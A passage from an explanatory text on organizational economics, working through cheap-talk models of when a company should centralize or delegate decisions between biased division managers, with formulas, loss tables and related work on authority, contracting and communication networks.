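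Antíc and Persico (2022), in *Equilibrium Selection Through Forward Induction in Cheap Talk Games*, offer a third argument. Before talking, the speaker and listener each choose their preferences at a cost. Some choices are worthwhile only to a person who expects the most informative conversation to follow, so the other side can infer that expectation from the choice. They assume that almost every combination of preferences leaves a finite number of equilibria. They think the argument extends to biases that grow in proportion to the facts, but the proportional bias between two divisions leaves infinitely many equilibria, so their proof does not cover it as it stands.

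Together these arguments make a complete breakdown of communication look unlikely, at least among people who already share a language and keep adjusting to each other. It is less clear how far their vocabulary develops. Whether people get beyond "above" and "below" in practice has to be tested in laboratory experiments.

### What if they talked for longer?

In the model, each manager sends one message, and both send them at the same time. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that more rounds of messages can produce outcomes that one round cannot, even when only one side has information, citing work by Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart and by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan. They use one round because a company cannot script informal conversation, and because nobody then knew the best way to structure communication even in Crawford and Sobel's simplest example.

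Extra rounds can help by making the manager unsure how the conversation will go. With the single manager whose bias is 0.1, the best single report leaves headquarters with an average loss of 0.0308. In a longer conversation, the manager first says whether x is above 0.2. If it is, the two hold a lottery that neither can control, for instance by naming random numbers at the same moment. With probability 5/9, the manager then says whether x is above 0.4. Otherwise the conversation ends.

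A manager at exactly 0.2 would like a design of 0.3. Saying "below 0.2" leads headquarters to choose 0.1, while saying "above" leads to 0.3 if the talk continues and 0.6 if it stops. The risk of 0.6 offsets the attraction of 0.3, so the manager is indifferent between the two messages and the border at 0.2 holds. It could not hold without this lottery. Headquarters' average loss falls by less than 3 per cent, to 0.0300, while delegating the decision would cut it to 0.0100.

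For the two divisions, a longer conversation could also add only a limited amount. At λ = 0.75 and δ = 1, headquarters already learns 93 per cent of the variance in local conditions, and each division learns 88 per cent of the variance in the other's, so a longer conversation could add at most 7 and 12 percentage points. Because the gap between them is only about 5 points, it could still change whether headquarters or the divisions learn more. Managers who meet every week may have more chance to develop a subtle exchange than managers who send reports upwards.

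Talking in turn can make communication worse. Suppose headquarters has heard from Japan and now puts Japanese tastes at 0.5, and the American manager knows this. The American manager will want to exaggerate the distance between American tastes and 0.5, since headquarters will compromise between the two. American reports become precise near 0.5 and very coarse at the far end of the scale, because the ranges they give widen with distance from 0.5. On average, the communication loss on the second report rises from 0.07 to about 0.13. Headquarters therefore has some reason to collect the second report before the second manager has seen the first.

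## When does centralization win?

Headquarters receives more reports, but the managers observe their own markets directly. Which advantage matters more depends on how the people who choose the designs use their information.

### How the messages turn into designs

Let m1 and m2 stand for the listener's best estimates of American and Japanese tastes after the messages. Headquarters treats these estimates as if they were the facts and chooses

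d1 = γ × m1 + (1 − γ) × m2, where γ = (1 + 2δ)/(1 + 4δ)

For d2 it swaps the two weights.

Under decentralization each manager has to guess the other's design, while the other is guessing too. Alonso and colleagues can solve this because both managers know what they have told each other. Rearranged slightly, their solution for the American design is

d1 = [(λ + δ)/(λ + 2δ)] × m1 + [δ/(λ + 2δ)] × m2 + [λ/(λ + δ)] × (θ1 − m1)

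The first two terms add up to the design that the Japanese manager expects. The last term is a private correction by the American manager, who knows the error in the estimate m1 and adjusts the design to partly offset it.

Suppose δ = 1 and λ = 0.75, American tastes are as far from average as they can be (θ1 = 1) and Japanese tastes are exactly average (θ2 = 0). Headquarters learns only that American tastes lie between 0.36 and 1, so it estimates 0.68 and chooses designs of 0.41 and 0.27. The Japanese manager learns less, only that they lie between 0.21 and 1, and chooses 0.22. The American manager chooses 0.55, of which 0.17 is the private correction. The managers' designs fit the two markets better, with an adaptation loss of 0.25 against 0.42 for headquarters. But their designs are further apart, so the coordination loss is 0.22 against 0.04. In total the company loses 0.47 if the managers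 decide and 0.46 if headquarters does.

### The average loss under each structure

Averaging over all possible tastes gives one formula for each structure. As before, the variances of American and Japanese tastes add up to 1, so the formulas give losses per unit of total variance. S_C is the communication loss when managers report to headquarters, and S_D is the loss when they write to each other.

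Loss if headquarters decides = A_C + (1 − A_C) × S_C

Loss if the divisions decide = A_D + B_D × S_D

The three coefficients are

A_C = 2δ/(1 + 4δ)

A_D = 2δ(λ² + δ)/(λ + 2δ)²

B_D = δ²(4λ³ + 6λ²δ + 2δ² − λ²)/[(λ + δ)²(λ + 2δ)²]

A_C is the first-best loss, and 1 − A_C is the extra loss for each unit of variance that headquarters doesn't learn, as in the company without bias.

A_D is what the company would lose if both managers knew everything but still favored their own divisions. It equals A_C when λ is 1/2 and exceeds it for any stronger bias, as long as δ is above zero. B_D is the extra loss for each unit of variance that one manager fails to convey to the other. B_D is smaller than 1 − A_C because information that stays with the American manager still shapes the American design, and only the Japanese design fails to adjust to it.

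At δ = 1 and λ = 0.75, A_C is 0.400 and A_D is 0.413, so biased choices alone add 0.013 to the divisions' loss. Headquarters misses 6.9 per cent of the variance and loses 0.600 per unit missed, which adds 0.041 to its loss. The divisions miss 12.4 per cent but lose only 0.281 per unit, which adds 0.035 to theirs. The managers lose less through poor information, even though they tell each other less, but the difference is too small to offset their bias. The total loss is 0.441 under centralization and 0.448 under decentralization.

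### Adaptation against coordination

Alonso and colleagues prove that whenever managers have any own-division bias and δ is above zero, decentralization has the lower adaptation loss and centralization has the lower coordination loss. They call these differences the adaptation advantage of decentralization and the coordination advantage of centralization. Centralization wins when its coordination advantage, counted for both divisions, is larger than decentralization's adaptation advantage.

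When the divisions choose their own designs, they adapt better to their markets because headquarters never hears the whole truth about either one. They coordinate worse because each manager ignores part of the loss that a mismatch causes the other division, and neither knows exactly what the other will choose. Headquarters chooses both designs when it is in charge, so it always knows how far apart they are.

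For δ = 1, the losses per unit of variance are:

| Own-division bias λ | Who decides | Adaptation loss | Coordination loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (first best) | Either | 0.3200 | 0.0800 | 0.4000 |
| 0.6 | Headquarters | 0.3443 | 0.0771 | 0.4214 |
| 0.6 | Divisions | 0.3019 | 0.1177 | 0.4196 |
| 0.75 | Headquarters | 0.3669 | 0.0745 | 0.4414 |
| 0.75 | Divisions | 0.2722 | 0.1758 | 0.4480 |
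| 1 | Headquarters | 0.3880 | 0.0720 | 0.4600 |
| 1 | Divisions | 0.2273 | 0.2727 | 0.5000 |

At λ = 0.6, the divisions' adaptation advantage (0.042) slightly exceeds headquarters' coordination advantage (0.041), so the divisions should decide. At λ = 0.75, the coordination advantage is larger (0.101 against 0.095), so headquarters should decide.

When managers choose the designs, stronger bias makes them fit their own markets more closely than the first best would, which worsens coordination. A headquarters learns less from the managers as their bias grows, so it moves both designs towards the average. The designs are then closer together than they would be with full information, and headquarters' coordination loss falls slightly as its total loss rises.

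### Where the boundary lies

Subtracting one loss formula from the other shows exactly when centralization is better. For λ above 1/2 and δ above zero, it wins if this expression is positive and loses if it is negative:

2δ³(4λ − 1)(28λ − 17) + 2δ²(5λ − 1)(16λ² − 3λ − 5) + λδ(50λ² − 51λ + 7) − λ²(5λ − 1)

When δ is close to zero, only the last term matters, and it is always negative. When δ is very large, the first term outweighs the rest, and its sign depends on whether λ is above 17/28, or about 0.607. From this Alonso and colleagues derive their main proposition:

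- If λ is between 1/2 and 17/28, decentralization is strictly better at every positive, finite δ, however large.
- If δ is positive but below about 0.193, decentralization is strictly better at every λ above 1/2, even when managers care about nothing but their own division.
- If δ is above 0.193, there is a cut-off value of λ, which is always higher than 17/28. Decentralization is strictly better below the cut-off and centralization is strictly better above it.

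Centralization and decentralization perform equally well when λ is 1/2, when δ is zero, and in the limit as δ goes to infinity. In the first two cases nobody has a reason to mislead anyone, and in the limit both structures lead to the same single design.

The cut-off falls as coordination matters more:

| Need for coordination δ | Centralization wins if λ is above | Weight on own division's profit relative to the other's |
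|---|---|---|
| 0.19 or less | never | – |
| 0.25 | 0.868 | 6.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.714 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.657 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.612 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Limit as δ grows | 0.607 | 1.5 to 1 |

If managers weight a dollar of their own division's profit one and a half times as heavily as a dollar earned by the other division, centralization never does better than decentralization, though this weight is just below the level at which it can. If they weight it twice as heavily, the company should centralize when δ is 1 or more.

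### Why slightly biased managers should decide

The result for small bias is surprising because it holds even when a mismatch between the designs would be ruinous. At λ = 1/2, both structures do equally well. As λ rises slightly above 1/2, the loss from biased choices grows only with the square of the bias, as with the single manager, while the loss of information grows in direct proportion to the bias.

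So near λ = 1/2 only the quality of the messages matters. At δ = 1 the managers miss about 1.8 times as much of each other's information as headquarters would, but each missing unit causes a loss 2.25 times as large under headquarters. The loss in excess of the first best is therefore 80 per cent as large under the managers as under headquarters. For any δ this ratio is 4δ/(1 + 4δ), which is less than 1.

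Under what economists call the Delegation Principle, a company should give decisions to the best-informed people as long as their incentives are close enough to its own. Alonso and colleagues show that this principle holds even when every decision also depends on what somebody else reports.

### Why weakly linked divisions should decide

When δ is small, the case for decentralization does not depend on the managers being nearly unbiased. Suppose δ = 0.1 and the managers are completely selfish (λ = 1). Headquarters then misses only 2.7 per cent of the variance in local tastes, while each manager misses 23 per cent of the variance in tastes in the other's market. Across both markets, headquarters knows more than either manager. Alonso and colleagues point out that this can happen even though headquarters observes nothing for itself.

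Headquarters still does worse. Its missing information adds 0.857 per unit to the loss, because at δ = 0.1 a design should mostly follow its own market, and headquarters lacks some of the information about that market. The managers' missing information adds only 0.021 per unit, because neither manager has much use for it. Bias in the managers' decisions adds 0.010 to the first-best loss of 0.143. The total loss is 0.158 if the managers decide and 0.166 if headquarters does.

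### How much is at stake

Most of the differences between the two structures are small. At δ = 1, the extra loss from choosing the wrong structure is 0.4 per cent of the total loss when λ is 0.6 and 1.5 per cent when it is 0.75. It reaches about 9 per cent only when managers are completely selfish. The proposition is correct that decentralization wins at λ = 0.6 and δ = 10, but its advantage there is 0.00009 on a loss of 0.51, which no company could detect.

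The gaps look larger as a share of the loss the company could avoid, which is the loss above the first best. At δ = 1, with completely selfish managers, that loss is 0.06 when headquarters decides and 0.10 when the managers decide.

The model's boundary between centralization and decentralization is a poor guide for a company near it, because the gaps there are small. The headquarters in the model costs nothing to run, takes no time and has no preferences of its own. A modest salary bill or a delay of a few weeks could outweigh a difference of 1 or 2 per cent in either direction.

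Reducing the bias would help more than centralizing decisions. At δ = 1, lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.6 saves 0.020 if headquarters decides and 0.028 if the divisions do. Moving decisions from the divisions to headquarters at λ = 0.75 saves only 0.007.

Centralizing when the divisions would have done better always loses less than 0.01 per unit of variance. Decentralizing when headquarters would have done better can lose 0.041 if managers are completely selfish and δ is about 1.3. A company that can't tell how biased its managers are therefore risks more by letting them decide, at least if its headquarters is as impartial as the one in the model.

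### Why "more coordination, so centralize" fails

A plain-language account of research by Alonso and colleagues opens with two views on coordinating the American intelligence agencies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the politician Jim Ramstad argued that the agencies needed better coordination and therefore an overall director. The military consultant Joe Galloway thought some competition and independence among them was good. Ramstad's reasoning is natural because centralization always coordinates better, and a greater need for coordination seems bound to make that advantage more valuable.

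The flaw in this argument is that centralization's coordination advantage doesn't stay the same size. When λ = 0.6 and δ rises from 1 to 10, any given gap between the designs costs ten times as much. If the managers left their designs where they were, the case for headquarters would become overwhelming. But they bear much of that cost themselves, so they listen to each other more closely and bring the designs together. The coordination advantage of centralization falls from 0.041 to 0.008. The managers' reports to headquarters also get worse. The adaptation advantage of decentralization falls from 0.042 to just over 0.008, but remains slightly larger than the coordination advantage of centralization.

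With more bias, centralization does win for large enough δ, but its lead doesn't keep growing. For λ = 0.75 the losses are:

| Need for coordination δ | First best | Headquarters decides | Divisions decide | Better structure, and by how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.158 | 0.151 | Divisions, 0.0079 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.368 | 0.371 | Headquarters, 0.0022 |
| 1.5 | 0.429 | 0.473 | 0.480 | Headquarters, 0.0072 |
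| 10 | 0.488 | 0.537 | 0.539 | Headquarters, 0.0026 |
| Limit as δ grows | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.550 | Tie |

Centralization starts to outperform decentralization when δ reaches about 0.39. Its advantage is largest when δ is around 1.5, then gradually shrinks as δ rises further. Centralization is most useful when the divisions affect each other enough to cause serious losses, but not so much that they would deal with the problem themselves.

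### Where the argument still holds

The simple argument is right about the direction of change. The cut-off for λ only falls as δ rises, so a greater need for coordination can turn a company that should decentralize into one that should centralize, but never the reverse. The argument is also right when managers can't talk to each other, because a headquarters with even a little information then does better than they do if δ is large, as the unbiased case showed.

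Centralization wins more often when the divisions are not alike. The *Supplementary Appendices* (2006) to the paper prove that if one manager moves first, or if the divisions differ in size or in their need for coordination, centralization wins at any λ above 1/2 once coordination matters enough. Decentralization still wins, though, when bias is small and the divisions are not too unequal in size.

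Whether centralization wins also depends on how the divisions are linked. In *Organizing to Adapt and Compete*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2015) studied a company whose two divisions choose how much to produce instead of what to design. Each manager again knows only local demand, but now one division's output can raise or lower the other's costs. If it lowers them, perhaps because both use a component that is cheaper to make in bulk, strong demand in one market is a reason for both divisions to expand. When biases are small, headquarters should decide if and only if this effect is strong enough, whereas in the design company the divisions should always decide when biases are small.

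The difference comes from how the divisions should respond to news. In the design company, a stronger link makes each design respond less to its own market, whereas in the production company, coordination lets both divisions respond more strongly to changes in demand. Knowing something about both markets can then be worth more than knowing everything about one, and headquarters can even adapt to local conditions better than the divisions, which never happens in the design company. If one division's output instead raises the other's costs, for example because both use the same overstretched IT department, the earlier result holds again and slightly biased managers should make their own decisions.

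## Which assumptions does the result depend on?

In the model of Alonso and colleagues, decentralization can beat centralization only because headquarters can't commit itself to a rule for using the managers' reports. If it could, it could match the results of any decentralized arrangement, by an argument economists call the revelation principle. Headquarters would ask both managers for the facts and promise to order the designs that managers with those facts would have chosen under decentralization. A manager who lied about local tastes would then get the same result as a manager who had acted, under decentralization, as if tastes were different. Managers could already have done that and didn't want to, so they have no reason to lie now. Headquarters would get the same designs as under decentralization, and could look for a promise that works better.

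When the single manager always wants a design 0.1 above the company's ideal, the company's average loss under delegation is 0.0100. Headquarters can match that by promising to order a design 0.1 above whatever the manager reports, which gives the manager no reason to misreport. If it also promises never to go above 0.9, the loss falls to 0.0087. Headquarters can get the same result without a report by announcing the ceiling of 0.9 and letting the manager choose, so its promise amounts to delegation within limits.

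Such promises are hard to keep. When the manager reports 0.5, headquarters knows that 0.5 is the best design, but it has promised to order 0.6. If it orders 0.5 instead, the manager will inflate the next report, and headquarters will again get only vague advice.

A headquarters that can also promise payments can remove the bias altogether. If λ = 0.75, for example, it can add to each manager's pay half of the other division's profit, calculated from the other manager's report. The American manager then puts a weight of 0.75 on American profit and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 on Japanese profit. Both managers' interests now match the company's, so both tell the truth and headquarters reaches the first best.

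The principle also depends on the assumptions that communication takes no time or resources, that the centre can process any amount of information, that contracts can be as complicated as necessary and that agents don't collude. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, compares the principle with Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner's claim, in the 1930s debate over socialism, that a planner could copy whatever incentives a market provides. In Hayek's view, markets are useful because communication does take time and resources and a planner can process only so much information, and the principle leaves out both.

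### Too few words

Limits on communication can reverse the ranking. In the single-manager example, a headquarters that can receive only two different messages can order only two different designs. Whatever it promises, it loses at least 0.0208, about twice what it loses by letting the manager decide.

Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1992), in *A theory of responsibility centers*, compared the two structures when a buyer needs inputs from two suppliers and only the suppliers know their own costs. The buyer can deal with both, or it can hire one as prime contractor and leave the other to that firm. A prime contractor tends to keep too much of the work, because it can earn more by squeezing the subcontractor. It also knows what the subcontract costs while the buyer doesn't, so it can add a margin there too. Mookherjee explains that with unlimited communication the buyer can at best cancel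 out these problems, and only if three conditions hold:

- The buyer can observe how the suppliers split the work, or what the contractor pays the subcontractor. It can then subsidize outsourcing.
- The contractor signs with the buyer before talking to the subcontractor.
- The contractor doesn't mind risk and can bear a loss, so the buyer can charge in advance for the extra profit.

When each supplier can send only a limited number of messages but its costs can take any value on a continuous scale, the buyer does strictly better by using a prime contractor than by dealing with both suppliers. This holds for any finite number of messages, given the same conditions as before and a technical one about the shape of the cost function. The contractor can fit the split of work to its own exact costs, whereas the buyer could respond only to a rough report. The buyer hears less when it uses a contractor,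 so it sets its subsidy less precisely, but this loss is smaller than the gain from the better split of work. *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* (1997), by the same three economists, limits the number of contingencies in a contract instead of the number of messages and reaches the same ranking.

The result covers only centralized schemes in which suppliers report at the same time or in two stages. Mookherjee notes that nobody knows whether a longer exchange would let the buyer do as well under centralization as under delegation. If any of the three conditions fails, the buyer should in some cases deal with both suppliers.

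The result also depends on the two suppliers not colluding. The outsourcing subsidy gives them a reason to overstate how much work the subcontractor did and share the money. If they can make secret side deals under either structure, and the same supplier always proposes them, a version of the revelation principle holds again. A buyer who can deal with both suppliers can copy the prime contract by offering one of them nothing. In Mookherjee's work with Masatoshi Tsumagari, dealing with both is strictly better, because a subcontractor who can turn down the side deal and go straight to the buyer gets better terms and therefore does more of the work.

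### When the divisions should move together

In the production company, where one division's output can lower the other's costs, headquarters can do better than the managers even when they are only slightly biased. To explain why, Alonso and colleagues first assume that nobody is biased. Headquarters knows a little about demand in both markets, and each manager knows a lot about demand in one.

Let t be the strength of the link, meaning how many units one division should add or cut when the other adds one. Suppose t is 0.6, and American demand rises enough to justify 50 more units if the American division acts alone. The American expansion lowers Japan's costs, which makes it worthwhile for Japan to expand, which lowers American costs again, and so on. With full information, America adds 78 units and Japan 47. If the Japanese manager never hears about American demand, Japan adds nothing and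 America adds only 50.

To compare the structures, let D be the variance in a market's demand that its own manager can't predict, H the variance that headquarters can't predict, and B the variance that the other division's manager can't predict. D is the smallest and B the largest. Centralization is better than decentralization if

t² / (1 − t²) > (H − D) / (B − H)

When managers know their own markets exactly and nothing about each other's, and total variance is 1, this simplifies to t² > H. A headquarters that misses a quarter of the variance therefore does better than the managers once t exceeds 0.5 in size. If headquarters knows so little that H is closer to B than to D, the company should leave headquarters out and put one division manager in charge of both divisions once t exceeds about 0.71.

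The argument for decentralization that managers could copy headquarters fails because these managers haven't heard what headquarters knows. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that they rule out efficient communication between the managers. They then reintroduce bias to explain why the managers might learn less from each other than headquarters learns from them.

When one division's output lowers the other's costs, an American manager who reports strong demand gets the Japanese division to expand, which helps the American division. But the report also leads headquarters to expand American output more than the manager would like, because headquarters counts the full benefit to the Japanese division. These motives partly cancel out, leaving a mild incentive to understate demand. Headquarters then learns at least as much from each manager as the other manager would, whatever the bias. When output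 raises the other division's costs, both motives push managers to overstate demand. If this effect on costs is strong and bias is small, managers tell headquarters less than they tell each other, and headquarters loses its advantage in information.

The production model also implies that competition can favor centralization, although many people expect it to favor decentralization because firms have to respond faster to local changes. When competition makes customers more sensitive to price, a given change in costs has a larger effect on how much a division should produce, so the divisions' decisions are more closely linked. Suppose headquarters misses a quarter of the variance, and price sensitivity rises from 1 to 1.5, which raises the size of t from 0.4 to 0.6. The gain from responding to demand, per unit of variance, rises from 0.50 to 0.75 if the managers decide and from 0.45 to 0.88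 if headquarters does. Competition that only reduces the level of demand doesn't affect who should decide.

Alonso and colleagues cite Unilever, which was highly decentralized until 1999 and then centralized in several steps. In 2007 its chief executive, Patrick Cescau, attributed the change to global competition, but one company's account of its own reorganization is weak evidence. Studies of manufacturing plants find that more competition is associated with more delegation to plant managers, though Alonso and colleagues respond that a plant manager's job differs from a division manager's.

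### Managers who have to find things out

The design company's regional managers know local tastes without any effort. Real managers have to pay for surveys or spend months with customers, and will do so only if they expect the results to change a decision in their favor. Liu and Migrow (2022), in *When does centralization undermine adaptation?*, let managers choose whether to gather the facts. Managers can withhold what they find, but they can't invent or exaggerate evidence as they could in cheap talk, because others can check what they disclose.

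If managers know exactly how headquarters weighs each division's performance, centralization may always produce more information than decentralization, and even lead to decisions that fit local conditions better. But if they are unsure of the weights, centralization can do badly, especially when coordination is very important. Decentralization can then be the better choice, no matter how strong the need for coordination is.

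A simplified case helps to explain why. Suppose coordination matters so much that the company will sell a single design in both markets, and each manager cares only about the home division. If headquarters always weighs the markets equally, a manager who investigates and discloses local tastes moves the design halfway towards them. Because losses are squared, this removes 75 per cent of the manager's loss from unusual tastes. If headquarters will instead end up caring only about America or only about Japan, with equal chances, the design moves all the way towards the manager's home market or not at all, so the research removes only 50 per cent of the loss on average. A manager whose research costs the equivalent of 60 per cent of that loss will do it when the weights are equal and skip it when they are uncertain.

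If two managers choose their own designs and matching matters very much to them, they will choose designs halfway between what their markets need, whatever headquarters thinks of those markets, so their incentive to investigate stays at 75 per cent. If the designs don't need to match at all, uncertainty about the weights does no harm, because headquarters will fit each design to its own market.

Weights can be uncertain because markets change, even if the boss is consistent. An earlier version of the work, *Designing organizations in volatile markets* (2019), mentions exchange rates and the changing prospects of different products, either of which can suddenly make one market worth more than another. A headquarters that makes all the decisions has the advantage of being able to shift its attention to the more valuable market, but this flexibility also makes managers less willing to do the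 research. The way managers are paid can help. In *The Design of Information Acquisition and Sharing*, Migrow and Squintani (2023) find that headquarters should tie each division's pay to the other's performance when the divisions' information is highly correlated and not too expensive to gather.

### Orders that people choose to follow

In the two-division model, the company makes its decisions once, and whoever holds a decision right uses it. In a lasting relationship, managers can also reward and punish each other over time, and subordinates can ignore orders. The management writer Chester Barnard argued that the people who receive an order decide whether it has any authority. *Simon Says?* (Rantakari 2018) builds a model on that idea. Two employees always carry out their own tasks, and no contract can force them to do anything. Either they study their tasks, tell each other what they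 find and agree on a plan, or a superior studies both tasks and tells each employee what to do.

In each period, each employee either cooperates or pursues a local opportunity. The opportunity may be good or poor, with equal chances. With one set of values that fits the model, the payoffs are:

| What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 each |
| Both pursue their own opportunities | 0.6 each |
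| One pursues an opportunity while the other cooperates | 1.9 for the one pursuing it if it is good, 1.1 if it is poor; the other gets 0.4 if their own opportunity is poor and loses 0.4 if it is good |

The best plan is for both employees to cooperate, unless one has a good opportunity and the other a poor one. In that case, the employee with the good opportunity should take it while the other accommodates, which gives a combined payoff of 2.3 instead of 2.

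Employees are most tempted to abandon the plan when both opportunities are good, because each knows that deviating would bring 1.9 instead of the 1 from cooperating. If studying a task reduces an employee's payoff by 0.05, employees can sustain the plan by themselves only if they value a payoff next period at 68 per cent or more of the same payoff now. Less patient employees will take the extra 0.9 now, even though doing so ends their cooperation.

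A superior can reduce the temptation to disobey by telling each employee only "cooperate" or "go ahead", without giving reasons or revealing the other employee's orders. An employee who hears "cooperate" could be in three equally likely situations, and disobeying gains as much as 0.9 in only one of them. The average gain is 0.4. Employees could still spend 0.05 to study their own tasks before deciding whether to obey, but they would find the large gain only one time in three. For employees to obey, an informed one must stand to lose at least 0.9 if the relationship ends, and an uninformed one at least 0.75. These figures leave out what the superior has to be paid.

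Rantakari finds that very patient employees should coordinate by themselves, because they can be trusted with the facts and can study their own tasks with less effort than a superior can. The case for authority is strongest when employees are moderately patient, and authority is then better unless studying the tasks takes the superior much more effort. When employees are even less patient, a superior also has to allow more selfish behavior, and it again becomes better to leave studying the tasks to the employees.

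In the published version, *Simon says? Equilibrium obedience and the limits of authority* (2025), one player studies both tasks and instructs the other. Withholding information is still an advantage, but the main drawback is that the superior is tempted to exploit the subordinate's ignorance. The superior is valuable here because it withholds information from the subordinate, whereas headquarters in the two-division company is valuable partly because managers share information with it.

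### More than two people talking

With several divisions, managers can choose whom to be honest with. In *Strategic Communication Networks*, Hagenbach and Koessler (2010) study a group in which everyone wants to act like the others and to fit the same outside conditions, though each has a slight bias in one direction. Whether two members talk honestly depends on how far apart their preferences are, how many others they talk to, and what those others want. The group's expected welfare always rises as more members talk honestly, although a particular member may prefer a smaller network.

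Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani (2013) also find that whether people are honest with a listener depends on how many others are honest with that listener. According to an earlier draft, *Strategic Information Transmission in Networks* (2009), each person is less willing to be truthful when more people report to the same listener.

To see why, suppose a listener is trying to estimate a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The listener and each colleague have one yes-or-no clue, and the chance of a "yes" equals the number. A colleague would like the listener to choose something 0.08 higher than the listener wants. If only this colleague reports, turning a "no" into a "yes" raises the listener's estimate by 0.25. That overshoots by so much that the colleague prefers to tell the truth. As more colleagues report, a single false "yes" moves the estimate less, until the lie is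 about the right size:

| Honest reporters | How far one false report moves the estimate | Largest gap in preferences at which reporters stay honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.143 | 0.071 |

With a gap of 0.08, three colleagues can be honest with the listener but four can't. A centre that collects reports from everyone about the same question can therefore get only a limited number of honest ones, even if it can read every message.

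Galeotti and colleagues also show that it matters how evenly honest messages are spread among decision makers. In the example, suppose two decision makers receive four honest reports between them. Their combined expected squared error is 0.067 if each gets two reports and 0.079 if one gets all four, because a listener learns the most from the first few reports.

Pin (2026), in *Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs*, adds a cost of keeping up each contact. Agents want to be accurate and to match their contacts, and a contact is worth having only if it gives both sides reason to tell the truth. The analysis points towards closed groups in which every member talks to every other.

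These limits on honesty apply most directly when people report on the same question. In the two-division company, a report about Japanese tastes doesn't make headquarters surer about American tastes, so it doesn't make a small lie about America easier to get away with.

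## What if the divisions differ or authority is split unevenly?

So far, the two divisions have needed each other equally, and either headquarters made both decisions or each manager made one. In real companies, dependence and authority are often less even. *Governing Adaptation* (Rantakari, 2008) gives the example of a small division developing a new product beside a large division with an established one. Suppose the large division makes phones and the small one is designing a watch. The watch is of little use unless it works with the phone, but the phone sells well without the watch.

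Rantakari describes each division's need for coordination by its dependency r, a number between 0 and 1. A division's loss is

(1 − r) × (own design − own ideal)² + r × (own design − other design)²

If the watch division has r = 0.95, it puts 95 per cent of the weight on matching the phone and 5 per cent on pleasing watch buyers. When both divisions have the same r, r = δ/(1 + δ), so r = 0.5 describes the company with δ = 1. Each manager knows the ideal design for their own division, cares only about that division (λ = 1) and can communicate only through cheap talk.

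### Four ways to assign two decisions

Rantakari adds two mixed structures to centralization and decentralization. Under partial centralization, headquarters chooses one design and a manager chooses the other. Under directional authority, one manager chooses both.

| Structure | Who reports to whom | What gets lost | When it does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralization | Each manager to the other | Each manager has to guess part of what the other will do | Both divisions have low dependency |
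| Centralization | Both managers to headquarters | Headquarters misses some of the facts about both markets | Dependency is medium to high and fairly equal |
| Partial centralization | The manager who keeps a decision reports to headquarters; the other manager reports to both of them | Headquarters misses some facts about the design it chooses and guesses part of what the remaining manager will do | One division depends much less than the other, or one is highly dependent and the other fairly dependent |
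| Directional authority | Reports have no effect, because the manager in charge ignores them | Everything about the other division's market | One division cares about little except matching the other |

Rantakari's *Essays in Organizational Economics* (2007), a thesis that includes a longer version of the article, contains formulas for all four structures. The next table applies them to five companies. The two markets are equally volatile, and their variances add up to 1. Losses can be compared only within a row, because a very dependent division has little stake in its own ideal design.

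| Dependency of the two divisions | Each manager decides | Headquarters decides both | Headquarters takes the less dependent division's design | Headquarters takes the more dependent division's design | Less dependent division's manager decides both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1539 | 0.1609 | 0.1579 | 0.1579 | 0.9000 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2300 | 0.2455 | 0.2455 | 0.5000 |
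| 0.05 and 0.4 | 0.2591 | 0.2342 | 0.2327 | 0.2604 | 0.6000 |
| 0.7 and 0.95 | 0.0495 | 0.0483 | 0.0532 | 0.0481 | 0.0500 |
| 0.1 and 0.95 | 0.0547 | 0.0527 | 0.0533 | 0.0540 | 0.0500 |

Each structure is best in one of the rows. The first two rows repeat the earlier result for equal divisions and completely selfish managers.

In the third row, the company should centralize only the less dependent division's design. That division's manager ignores nearly all of the coordination loss, so headquarters gains a lot by taking over the decision. The other manager bears eight-ninths of the coordination loss and so chooses almost the same design as headquarters would, while knowing the local market exactly. If everyone had full information, this arrangement would lose 0.2030, compared with 0.2024 at the first best.

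In the fourth row, headquarters should take over the more dependent division's design, but for a different reason. Headquarters would move that design further towards the other division than the more dependent division's manager would. The other manager, who keeps a decision, then has less reason to exaggerate, and the listener misses only 3.0 per cent of the variance in that manager's market, compared with 4.7 per cent under decentralization and 4.4 per cent under centralization. The designs favor the less dependent division more than they should, but the gain from better information slightly outweighs this. The advantage over full centralization is only about 0.3 per cent of the loss.

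### The phone and the watch

The last row is the phone company, with a dependency of 0.1 for the phone and 0.95 for the watch. The first best gives what phone buyers want 95 per cent of the weight in the phone design and 91 per cent in the watch design, for a loss of 0.0453.

If each manager decides, the watch manager learns almost everything about the phone, missing only 1.8 per cent of the variance, because the watch has to follow the phone. But what the watch manager misses does a lot of harm, because the phone manager acts on it and the watch manager doesn't, so the two designs fit together less well. These misunderstandings add 0.0074 to the company's loss, and the managers' selfish choices add 0.0019.

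Headquarters removes the selfish choices, but it has to learn about phone buyers from the phone manager, and its missing information also adds 0.0074.

Under directional authority, the phone manager makes both designs ideal for phone buyers. The phone division loses nothing, the designs match exactly and nobody needs to understand a message. Watch buyers get a design that isn't suited to them, but this counts for only 5 per cent of the watch division's loss, so the company loses 0.0500. If the watch manager made both decisions, the company would lose 0.9000. Rantakari notes that it may seem strange to give authority to the division that cares less about coordination. But the two designs have to match, so they should both suit the division where fit with customers matters most.

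Communication can also fail here because the phone manager would prefer not to hear from the watch manager. A phone manager who listens will adjust the phone a little towards the watch, and a watch manager who expects this will adapt the watch more to watch buyers. Over many decisions, the phone division loses more from this than it gains from better coordination. A manager with a dependency of 0.1 prefers not to listen when the other division's dependency is above about 0.51. If the two divisions are equally dependent, neither manager wants to listen when their dependency is above about 0.62.

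Ignoring messages works only if the other manager expects it, since a manager who has already received an informative message does better by using it. Managers would therefore have to make sure beforehand that they cannot understand the other division. Rantakari calls this strategic ignorance and warns that it can make a structure perform much worse than the table suggests.

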